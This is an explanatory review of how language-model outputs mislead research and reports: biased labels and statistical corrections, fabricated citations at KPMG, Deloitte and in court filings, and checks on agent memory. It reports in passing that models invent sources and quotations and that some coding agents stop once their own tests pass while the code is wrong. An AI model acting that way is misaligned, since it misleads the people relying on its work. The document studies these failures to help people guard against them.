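Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, estimated the difference in incivility between the parties in tweets by American legislators, controlling for chamber and gender. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with human labels but positive with labels from all ten combinations of language model and prompt. Eight of the ten positive results were statistically significant, so a study based on any of those eight would have reported the opposite of what the human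 labels show.

Some of these labels were poor, and the worst configuration got 48% of the tweets wrong. On two other datasets, the best models gave nearly the same coefficients as human labels. But a researcher who has only the model's labels can't tell whether human labels would give similar coefficients. A vote among models doesn't offer much protection against labelling errors either. The five best configurations all mislabelled the same 10.3% of tweets, and pairs of them shared an average of 52% of their combined errors, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

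A script written by a model can also repeat one mistake in every row. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested how well models prepare data from a long-running survey. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced plausible columns, but a recoding bug changed the estimated effect of economic activity on income at age 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60. Data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the right coefficient in all six regressions.

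Asking the model to look for such problems in advance may help more than asking it to review its work. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a procedure for planning, running and verifying data preparation. The share of hidden data problems it mentioned rose from about 74% to 90%. They attribute most of the improvement to the planning stage and more reliable delivery of the answer, and only about 6% to retries after self-critique.

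### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They use the term "LLM hacking" when a choice of model, prompt or setting leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels.

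| Source of labels | False effect found | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect, so it would differ in a field where most hypotheses are false. It also counts every change across the 0.05 significance threshold as an error, even when a borderline p-value moved only slightly. The false-positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses whose p-value with human labels was close to 0.05. But the risk stayed substantial well away from the threshold, so borderline results account for only some of the errors.

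The accuracy of the labels was a poor predictor of the risk of a wrong conclusion. In one task, some labels had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 93%, yet half the conclusions drawn from them were wrong. Models also did not do reliably better on tasks where human annotators agreed.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. By trying the available models and a few prompts per task, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and reverse 68.3% of the real effects. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to using a model that doesn't exist yet. In the paper's preregistered test, seven configurations produced a false result with the old model, and only one still did with the next eligible release. This guards against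 choosing a model because it gives the desired result, but the new model can still make errors.

Baumann and colleagues' best model was GPT-4o, which is now old. The reversed party coefficient came from newer models, including GPT-5.5-mini, so better models have not eliminated the problem.

### Subtracting the average error

Labelling a modest sample by hand can remove the bias from a total. Suppose someone hand-labels 500 randomly chosen complaints and compares the results with the model's labels. On average, the model will have wrongly flagged 3.5% of them and missed 1.5%, so it overstates the share by two points. Subtracting two points from the model's 32% gives 30%.

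In symbols, let $f_i$ be the model's label for a document (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $y_i$ the correct label. With $N$ documents, of which $n$ also have hand labels, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls the subtracted term the rectifier and extends the idea to medians and regressions, with confidence intervals that don't depend on the model being accurate. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the version for averages is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976.

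The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the rectifier with that in the model's average:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0496}{500}+\frac{0.2176}{10{,}000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The 500 hand labels alone give a margin of $1.96\sqrt{0.21/500}$, or 4.0 points. The correction does better because the difference between the two labels is zero for 95% of complaints and therefore varies much less than the labels themselves. Matching its precision with hand labels alone would take about 1,700 of them. (These margins treat the 10,000 complaints as a sample from a larger stream. For the share among just these 10,000, the corrected margin is about 1.9 points.)

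*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that using a model's labels cuts the number of hand labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's labels and the correct ones. Here $R^2$ is 0.78, so with a large enough pool of documents, about 110 hand labels would give the same precision as 500 used alone.

Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies a similar correction document by document, before the regression. It replaces each label with

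$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the correct label from the model's label and other known variables, $\pi_i$ is now the chance that the document was chosen for hand-labelling, and $r_i$ is 1 if it was chosen and 0 otherwise. If 5% of documents get a hand label, each error found in them counts 20 times, because it also stands for errors in the documents nobody checked. The resulting values can be negative or greater than one, so they are useless as labels for individual documents, but they have the right average.

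### A random sample and correct hand labels

The correction works because the average error in the random sample is, apart from chance, the average error in the whole collection. This may not hold if documents are chosen by convenience. Suppose a reviewer reads all 3,200 documents that the model flagged as complaints and removes the 350 false ones. That is more than six times as many documents as in the random sample, but the reported share falls to 28.5%, which is too low because the 150 complaints the model missed are still not counted.

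A researcher can check a larger share of the difficult documents, as long as every document has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation weights each checked document according to that chance.

The hand labels also have to be right, because the correction moves the total towards whatever the annotators decided. If they miss a tenth of the billing complaints, both their labels and the corrected estimate put the share at 27%. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated such errors for a regression, using two annotators who tended to err on the same difficult documents. In every scenario, none of the 1,000 simulated 95% intervals contained the true slope, even when the correction used the annotators' combined judgment. The estimated percentages were less affected, with a bias below one point, because the annotators' false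 positives and misses nearly cancelled.

Chew and Williams propose having an expert decide the correct labels for a random subset of the hand-checked sample. Their method uses the expert's labels to correct for the annotators' errors, then uses the corrected labels to correct for the model's errors. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and its typical error was 10–17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, except where the other labels carried almost no useful information.

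An analyst comparing groups has to estimate the model's error separately for each group. In the two-region example, the model overstates billing complaints by 2 points in one region and 5.5 in the other. A single correction calculated from all 500 hand labels subtracts the same amount from both regions, so the false difference of 3.5 points remains. Mozer shows that more hand labels can't fix this, because the same correction always cancels in the comparison.

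### What the correction costs

Correcting each region separately, using 250 hand labels per region, removes the false difference but widens the comparison's margin of error from 1.9 points to about 4.9. The corrected comparison would usually miss a real difference of three points.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested 21 ways of using hand labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without any correction, still produced false effects in 30–38% of cases. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with only 100 hand labels, but corrections also raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 hand labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

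That result seems to contradict the complaints example, in which the model's labels nearly halved the margin. Dataset size is one likely reason. Baumann and colleagues allowed hand labels to cover as much as 70% of a dataset, and a model's labels can add little when people have already labelled most of the documents.

Poor labels are another reason. The plain subtraction is more precise than hand labels alone only if the difference $f-y$ varies less than $y$ does, so it is also a bad choice for rare properties. If only 1% of complaints are about billing and the model is again 95% accurate, 500 hand labels alone give a margin of error of 0.9 points, while the corrected estimate has a margin of 2.0 points. For the tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hand-labelled a tenth of the data and got an interval 0.25 wide from those labels alone. Design-based supervised learning widened the interval to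 0.30 with the best language model and 0.46 with the worst. A weighted combination of three open models brought it back to about 0.25, so even the best arrangement of language models did not reduce the hand-labelling needed.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels less weight when they correlate weakly with the hand labels. But it has to estimate that correlation from the hand labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can add more error than the model's labels remove. For normally distributed data with $n$ hand labels, the basic version of PPI++ beats hand labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 hand labels and only 0.04 with 500, so the problem mostly affects very small samples. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the basic version's 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the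 time, even though the correlation was 0.81.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. Across four datasets, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both came closer, on average, to the results from full expert labelling than a small set of expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on one dataset it was worse than using the expert labels alone, and they couldn't explain why. They started at 200 expert labels because the methods were unstable below that. A team with good model labels, several hundred hand labels and a much larger collection can therefore expect these methods to help, but it should compare the corrected interval with the one from its hand labels alone.

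### A correct total with wrong records

Correcting the total to 30% leaves almost every individual mistake in place. The model mislabelled 500 of the 10,000 complaints, and the random sample of 500 would contain only about 25 of those. The other 475 errors no longer matter much if the firm only reports the percentage to its managers, but if it sends a refund form to everyone whose complaint the model flagged, about 330 people will still get one by mistake. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists tasks that need individual classifications among those the method isn't suited to.

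Systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a medical or social question, need a correct record of each study. A review may pool only a dozen trials, so one wrong number can change its result. Readers also consult the table of individual studies as well as the pooled estimate. Reviewers traditionally have two people extract the data independently and compare their results.

*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* summarises recent evaluations of models used for data extraction. A single model extracted about 80% of values correctly. Accuracy was 80–90% for simple items such as participants and locations, and notably lower for outcomes and study design. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same value independently and agreed, the value was correct 94% of the time. Hallucinated values fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Errors overall fell much less, probably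 because two models seldom invent the same number but may well misread the same confusing table.

The 94% doesn't cover the values on which the models disagreed. If each model is right 80% of the time, these figures imply that the two agree on between 68% and 85% of values, depending on how often one of them is right when they differ. Comparing them would then catch roughly three quarters or more of one model's errors, but a person would have to settle the 15–32% of values on which they differ. Of the values on which they agree, which nobody would check, 6% would still be wrong.

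A model can also check data extracted by a person. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, with errors in 5.2% of the data the model extracted. It recommends using the model as a second reviewer, which is safer than using it as the only extractor because a disagreement prompts someone to recheck the source paper. These percentages may not carry over to other reviews, since *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that most evaluations used one model, a small dataset or a single run, and that several let models assess their own output.

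Correcting individual labels doesn't always make the total more accurate, either. If half the complaints were about billing, the model's 250 false flags and 250 misses would cancel out. A reviewer who removed 200 of the false flags would cut wrong labels from 500 to 300 but lower the reported billing share from 50%, which was correct, to 48%.

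## Reports and court filings with invented citations

Citation errors can't cancel out as labelling errors sometimes do, because a reader who looks up a source needs that particular reference to be right. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026) and found that only five pointed accurately to a real source. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and faulty citations, so it had a commercial interest in finding errors.

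The company also judged whether the sources it could trace supported KPMG's claims. These counts come from its line-by-line verdicts:

| Citation | Number | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, altered details | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 | – | – | – |

Most of the altered citations had a paraphrased title, and many also had a wrong author or date. "Invented" is a little too strong for most of this list, since there was usually a real web page behind the citation. The claims were often worse than the references. KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The closest source was a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which mentioned none of those things. Another citation, for a Japanese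 railway's use of AI agents, led to a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

Some of GPTZero's verdicts are harsh. It rated one source as only partial support because the source was of poor quality, and it failed another because the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs late. But the main finding doesn't depend on GPTZero alone. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them.

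KPMG removed the report. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) reprints a statement in which KPMG said it was reviewing the circumstances and expected its staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". Sherman also repeats the charge that KPMG contradicted its own research, because the report had 55% of chief executives ranking AI as their top investment priority and a KPMG survey had 71%. That charge is weaker, because the survey figure was for executives who called AI "a top investment priority", which is easier to agree with, and GPTZero concedes there may be an innocent explanation.

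### Three levels of citation check

A checker can test whether a source exists, whether the citation describes it correctly, or whether the source supports the claim. Each test takes more work than the one before.

| Question | Who or what answers it | Cost | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program that searches a database | Almost nothing, if a good database exists | Wrong details, unsupported claims |
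| Do the title, author and date match? | A program that compares the citation with the database entry | Slightly more, since a person has to settle near matches | Unsupported claims with a perfect citation |
| Does the source support the claim? | A person, or a model that has the source's text | Minutes or hours of reading per citation | Misreadings, and sources that are wrong or out of date |

Anyone can do a first check of American case citations for free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. One looks up a single citation and opens the case. Another lets developers compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's collection, and flags any it can't find. A flagged case may be real but missing from the collection, so someone has to look for it elsewhere before calling it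 invented.

KPMG's sources were mostly company web pages and press releases, which are harder to look up because no single catalogue covers them. The number of citations an existence check would have flagged depends on how strictly it matched titles. A search for exact titles would have flagged about 40 of the 45. A looser search would have found the real pages behind 28 of those and flagged only the 12 that GPTZero couldn't trace. The second check would then have flagged the 28 for their altered details. Either way, KPMG would have known before publication that nearly all the citations had problems.

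KPMG could not have reliably identified the unsupported claims by looking for errors in the citations. Among the 33 traceable citations, details were altered in 17 of the 21 whose source did not fully support the claim (81%) and in 11 of the 12 whose source did (92%). Correcting every title would still have left 21 claims that went beyond their sources.

A crude version of the third check, such as a program that searched each source for the word "agent", would have done better. For ten of the 14 sources that did not support the claim, GPTZero's stated reason is that they never mention AI agents, so the program would probably have flagged most of these in seconds. But it would have passed the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, because the agents mentioned there are people. It might also have flagged some sources that supported their claims without using the word. The right search term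 is also much easier to choose after somebody has explained what was wrong with the report.

In law, the third check has to include whether the case is still valid. A lawyer can accurately cite a real decision for a point it makes without noticing that a higher court has overturned it. Commercial databases called citators track this, and the Free Law Project is building a free one.

### What a high catch rate leaves out

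GPTZero says its citation checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It gives no figure for the false alarm rate, but acknowledges that it is higher than the 1% miss rate because the tool flags any citation it can't verify online.

The missing false-alarm rate matters most for a careful author. Suppose a report has 100 citations, five of them flawed, and the tool catches all five. If it also flags 5% of the correct ones, the author has to check about ten citations, half of them flawed. If it flags 30%, the author has to check about 33 to find the same five. KPMG's list is a poor test of the false-alarm rate because only five of its citations were accurate, so even a tool with a 30% rate would have flagged only one or two of them.

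A false alarm does little harm if a person looks up the reference and leaves it alone. But if a model rewrites whatever the tool flags, it can replace a correct reference with a wrong one.

### Deloitte's reference list

Something similar seems to have happened at Deloitte, another large consulting firm. In July 2025 it delivered a review of the computer system that Australia uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The review attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written, and cited one of them on five different pages.

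Firms rarely disclose how such errors arose, but Deloitte (2025) had to explain its errors to the Department of Finance. At the end of the project, its staff gave AI tools the complete source list and the draft citations and asked them to complete the citations according to a style guide. They also asked the tools to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte wrote that people reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

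By that account, the tools were formatting references from a list they had been given rather than doing research, so the errors were unusually easy to catch. A simple program could have compared each finished citation with the source list and flagged every title that wasn't on it. If the list was right, this would have caught both books, an apparently non-existent journal article, and a real article cited under the wrong title.

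It would have missed a subtler problem with that last article. In *Urgent response requested*, a set of letters from the employment department that commissioned the review, Rishniw (2025) passed on a journalist's complaint about how Deloitte had used the article. The report cited it, under Terry Carney's name, to support principles for designing software, but according to the journalist, Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A reader would have had to open the article to notice the discrepancy.

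The court summary also contained errors. Newsday (2025) reported that the published version included a fabricated quotation from a federal judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic outside the firm, pointed out the errors.

Rishniw demanded a refund of the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors. CFO Dive confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of the contract's value of about A$440,000. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that staff had reviewed the output in line with company policy.

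Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, which led to a corrected version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) in September 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version in February 2026 with one that contained further corrections, according to its web page for the report.

A year after Deloitte's first refund, the government of Western Australia also asked the firm for one. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an A$166,000 study of a plan to merge three universities. The study cited sources that don't exist, which critics first pointed out on Reddit. The Guardian later found that the appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they add up to A$659 million. Recalculating the table would have caught this error, which a citation check would miss. Deloitte had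 disclosed that it used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, though this doesn't establish that AI got the sum wrong. The government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the findings.

### More than 2,300 court cases

Courts provide the longest record of such failures because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, and judges write down what they find. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had made up. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Invented citations are the most common type, but the total also includes false quotations, misrepresented cases, and a few decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Most of the cases involve people representing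 themselves, although Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

The total has more than tripled in a year, from the 690 cases that eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported in mid-December. But the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline.

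Some of that fall is probably due to delay in finding cases. Subtracting the four 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 older cases, about 250 more than the database held in mid-December 2025. The last two weeks of December can't account for all of the extra cases, so if the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin must have found many cases months after they were decided. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

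The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief, so a program that searches for quoted text would have had nothing to look for.

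None of these counts is an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the American hallucination cases known at the time by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells legal software, warns that this includes only the errors somebody caught. The 40 million also includes every case in which nobody used AI. Measuring the error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings. KPMG's report is even further from a random sample, since GPTZero found it with an automated search for reports with bad citations.

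These cases also can't show how often a single-pass pipeline was to blame. Social Science Space notes that in most of the court incidents up to December 2025, nobody identified the model. For the KPMG case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero infers from the pattern of errors that the citations came from an AI research tool whose output nobody checked. This is plausible, because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title. But the list would look the same if someone had reviewed it hurriedly and missed the errors, and Deloitte's account shows that this can happen.

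### Using one AI to check another

Reading every source takes time, so people may give the job to a second model. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that British business leaders are doing this even though they know AI makes mistakes. In the survey behind the article, by the research company GWI, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses. These answers help explain why leaders want a check, but they don't measure how many errors a second AI would have caught.

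A second AI is most useful when it can look things up. The Free Law Project lets several popular AI assistants search its court records, so a model can check whether a case exists instead of judging whether it sounds real. A model could also do much of the third check. Given the Verbund press release and KPMG's claim about household appliances, it would probably notice that they have little in common. Checking all 45 citations this way would cost very little compared with a consultant's time.

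A second opinion can be worthless if it doesn't include a search. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known court case in Charlotin's database, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up and that a search of a legal database would not have found. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

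Lu and colleagues found that a model from another family is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes, but it can still rely on the same sources. Trade magazines and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the resulting errors "secondary hallucinations". A second AI that searches the web to confirm one of KPMG's claims may find an article that repeats the claim and count the article as independent support.

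It's safer to give the second model the cited source and ask for the passage that supports the claim. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the source, and a person then has to read only a few lines. The person is still needed because a genuine passage about KPN's human agents could be mistaken for evidence of AI agents.

The other objection is that a second AI can't take responsibility for what it approves. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had failed as gatekeepers. The consulting firms also had to answer for the errors in their reports, whichever tool had made them. KPMG already expected its staff to verify sources, and Deloitte had trained its team to review AI output against the source material. If a second AI's approval persuades the person signing the report that somebody has read the sources, that person may be even less likely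 to open them.

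## Agents that keep no record of earlier mistakes

Deloitte could try to avoid repeating its mistakes after its first refund, but a pipeline without memory updates can't, because it starts every task from the same instructions.

Suppose a pipeline reads 50 filings a year that print last year's revenue in the first column, and the model reads the wrong column in 20% of them. That gives about ten errors every year. A check that catches and corrects 60% of them leaves four. If the check also stores a note about the columns after its first catch, and the note lowers the model's error rate to 2%, about one error gets through in the first year and fewer than one in each later year. But if the note names the wrong column and the model follows it, the model misreads all 50 filings.

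### Reflexion needed a result to reflect on

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential way to write such notes. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator judges the result. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The memory holds at most one to three lessons.

In one example, an agent in a simulated room had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to a desk without a lamp and failed. Its lesson was to go to desk 1, where it had seen the lamp, and the second attempt succeeded. That lesson is useful for retrying the same task in the same room, which is all the experiment tested, but it would be useless or misleading in another room.

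All the reported gains relied on some signal from outside the model, though the signals differed in quality. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. GPT-4 went from 39 to 51 correct answers out of 100. Huang and colleagues found that early self-correction experiments relied on the same help, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. The lessons did help, because agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had failed.

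The household tasks in ALFWorld, including the mug and lamp example, needed less help. The environment reports when a task is complete, and a hand-written rule ended any attempt that kept repeating itself or took more than 30 actions. Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent showed no improvement after four trials, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment.

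For programming, the model wrote its own tests, and a computer ran them. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The agent stopped as soon as its tests passed, and the results differed because 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the written lessons separately on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. The plain model solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. Without the lessons, the method solved 60%, no better than the plain model. Without the tests, it solved only 52%, because the model couldn't tell which programs were already right and kept editing them. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the drop to 52% is what one would expect from the studies of self-review.

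### Keeping the verdict with the memory

Later systems carry lessons over to new tasks, where a wrong lesson can do more damage. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's verdict with every memory. After each task, a language model reads the record of the run and scores it from 1 to 5 on four points: whether the agent completed the task, the evidence supports the result, the actions were valid, and the lesson would apply elsewhere. The model can see test output and error messages but not the benchmark's official grade. If the scores are borderline or inconsistent, it rereads the record, focusing on evidence and risks.

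MemGuard combines the scores into a reward and a confidence, both between 0 and 1. A memory becomes active only if the reward is at least 0.70 and the confidence at least 0.60. Otherwise MemGuard rejects it, holds it as provisional or stores it as a warning. In one case, an agent had to update a user's entry in an admin table. It filtered the table, edited the first visible row and got a confirmation message, but nothing in the run showed whose row it was. MemGuard therefore stored a warning to check the row's identity instead of a recipe for editing the first row.

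MemGuard uses the verdict again when a new task arrives. It first drops memories whose label or confidence makes them unsafe to use, then ranks the rest. Relevance to the task has a weight of 0.40 and the verifier's quality rating has a weight of 0.25. A risky verdict can subtract 0.30 from the score, a conflict with another memory 0.20, and staleness 0.15. MemGuard also uses the verdict to help decide which of two conflicting memories to keep.

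Wang, Dong and colleagues ran agents through four benchmarks as continuous streams of tasks. The results here are for Qwen-3.5-Plus, one of the four models they tested. Synapse stores past runs without checking them, and ReasoningBank writes lessons using a simple judgment of success or failure.

| Memory | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena (web tasks) | Mind2Web (web steps) | Average steps | Tokens per task |
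|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 76.6% | 44.2% | 42.3% | 23.9 | 78,500 |
| Synapse | 61.4% | 77.4% | 45.0% | 42.9% | 24.1 | 82,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6% | 80.1% | 50.5% | 46.2% | 22.0 | 84,000 |
| Verifier as a filter only | 64.8% | 81.9% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 21.1 | 81,700 |
| MemGuard | 67.4% | 83.6% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 19.9 | 81,000 |

Unchecked memory added less than one point on each benchmark and used 4% more tokens. Using the verifier only to decide what to store beat ReasoningBank by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Keeping the verifier's verdict and using it later added another 1.7 to 6.4 points. MemGuard took 17% fewer steps than the agent without memory but used 3% more tokens, because the verifier's calls and the longer prompts added more tokens than the shorter runs saved.

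Wang, Dong and colleagues reviewed 800 of the verifier's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those from Qwen-3.5-Plus and 83% of those from the smaller Qwen-3.5-Flash. They also compared nearly 52,000 verdicts with the official grades and found that the verifier passed 9.3% of failed runs. Its balanced accuracy of 88.1% implies that it also rejected about 14% of successful runs. Qwen-3.5-Plus fails 56% of WebArena tasks without memory. If a filter with these error rates chose which of those runs to store, about 12% of the stored runs would be failures.

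The later safeguards stopped some of the remaining errors. The 800 reviewed verdicts included 60 false accepts, and MemGuard kept 38 of those from becoming active memories. Of the other 22, agents retrieved 18, acted on 12 and then failed a task in six cases.

A less accurate verifier can remove the benefit of memory. When Wang, Dong and colleagues randomly corrupted 30% of the verifier's verdicts, Qwen-3.5-Plus with the filter alone did slightly worse than with no memory on three of the four benchmarks. MemGuard stayed ahead on all four. Random corruption probably does less harm than real errors, which tend to recur on the same kinds of task.

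Replacing MemGuard's verifier with one from another model family lowered the score in all eight tests, by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from another family help most. The drops here are small, but they suggest that this finding doesn't necessarily extend to judging memories.

### Checking the note or checking the answer

MemGuard's verifier judges a run after it has finished. A check can also examine each note as the agent writes it, or only the final answer. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which works best. Vestrum is a program that improves an agent's harness, the software that controls what a model retrieves, records and checks. It reads failed runs, tries changes and keeps those that help on a small set of development tasks. It can add a check at any point, or leave checks out entirely.

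AMA-Bench is a set of questions about long records of agents using tools. The harness takes notes as it reads, and Vestrum kept a check that compares each note with the passage it came from. In development, the check changed 17 of the 18 notes it examined, but that count doesn't show how many of those notes were wrong.

Auditors that looked at finished answers did worse:

| Auditor | Answers changed | Repaired | Broken |
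|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench, every answer | 82 of 120 | 5 | 9 |
| AMA-Bench, only questions about counts and states | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| LoCoMo (questions about long conversations), every answer | 22 | 2 | 6 |

The first auditor lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 26.3%. It repaired about 6% of the wrong answers (the recovery rate) and broke about 25% of the right ones (the harm rate). At that starting accuracy, the recovery rate had to be at least 0.42 times the harm rate to break even, but it was 0.24 times. On LoCoMo, the auditor broke six correct answers, three of them by replacing the answer with a remark that the material didn't settle the question.

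The first auditor probably failed mainly because its task was so broad. A lack of evidence can't explain the failure, because the auditor had the raw records and instructions to trust them over the draft. If a note says that an agent opened drawer 3, a model can check it with one short reading of the source passage that describes that action. But if the final question is how many drawers the agent opened, the model has to find every opened drawer in a record of hundreds of steps, which is as hard as answering the question in the first place. If it misses one, it replaces a correct count with a wrong one.

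Checking notes can also help more, because many later questions can depend on the same note. The check also has a clear rule for handling a mismatch, which is to change the note to agree with the passage. The more selective AMA-Bench auditor had a similarly clear rule, to keep the draft unless the raw record contradicted it, and it repaired more answers than it broke. Vestrum dropped this auditor because the check on notes had replaced it, so nobody knows whether the two would have worked well together.

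Parashar and colleagues tested two of the other checks by switching them off on new tasks. In UltraHorizon, an agent must work out the hidden rules of a simulated world, and the check replays logged observations against a proposed rule before the agent can commit to it. Without the check, the score on one group of tasks fell from 70.8 to 64.1. On LoCoMo, the check compares claims with the retrieved text when partial answers are combined, and removing it lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%. Both scores fell in all three repetitions. The checks accounted for about half of Vestrum's improvement over the original harness on these tasks.

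The case for early checks is still weaker than it looks from these figures. Vestrum ran only one search per benchmark, and Parashar and colleagues never ran the final tests with the check on AMA-Bench notes switched off. In development, a version with two answer auditors scored 82.2% over whole runs on LoCoMo, while the version they kept, which had no auditors, scored 80.3%. They argue, correctly, that the whole-run score mixes the auditors' effect with that of everything else in the pipeline, but this doesn't establish whether dropping the auditors was the right choice.

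An early check can also block progress. In an early version for UltraHorizon, the check worked alone and rejected so many rules that the agent committed to an answer in only two of six episodes. The check had a high catch rate, but the agent rarely fixed the wrong rules because it had no good way to find better ones.

### How a wrong memory spreads

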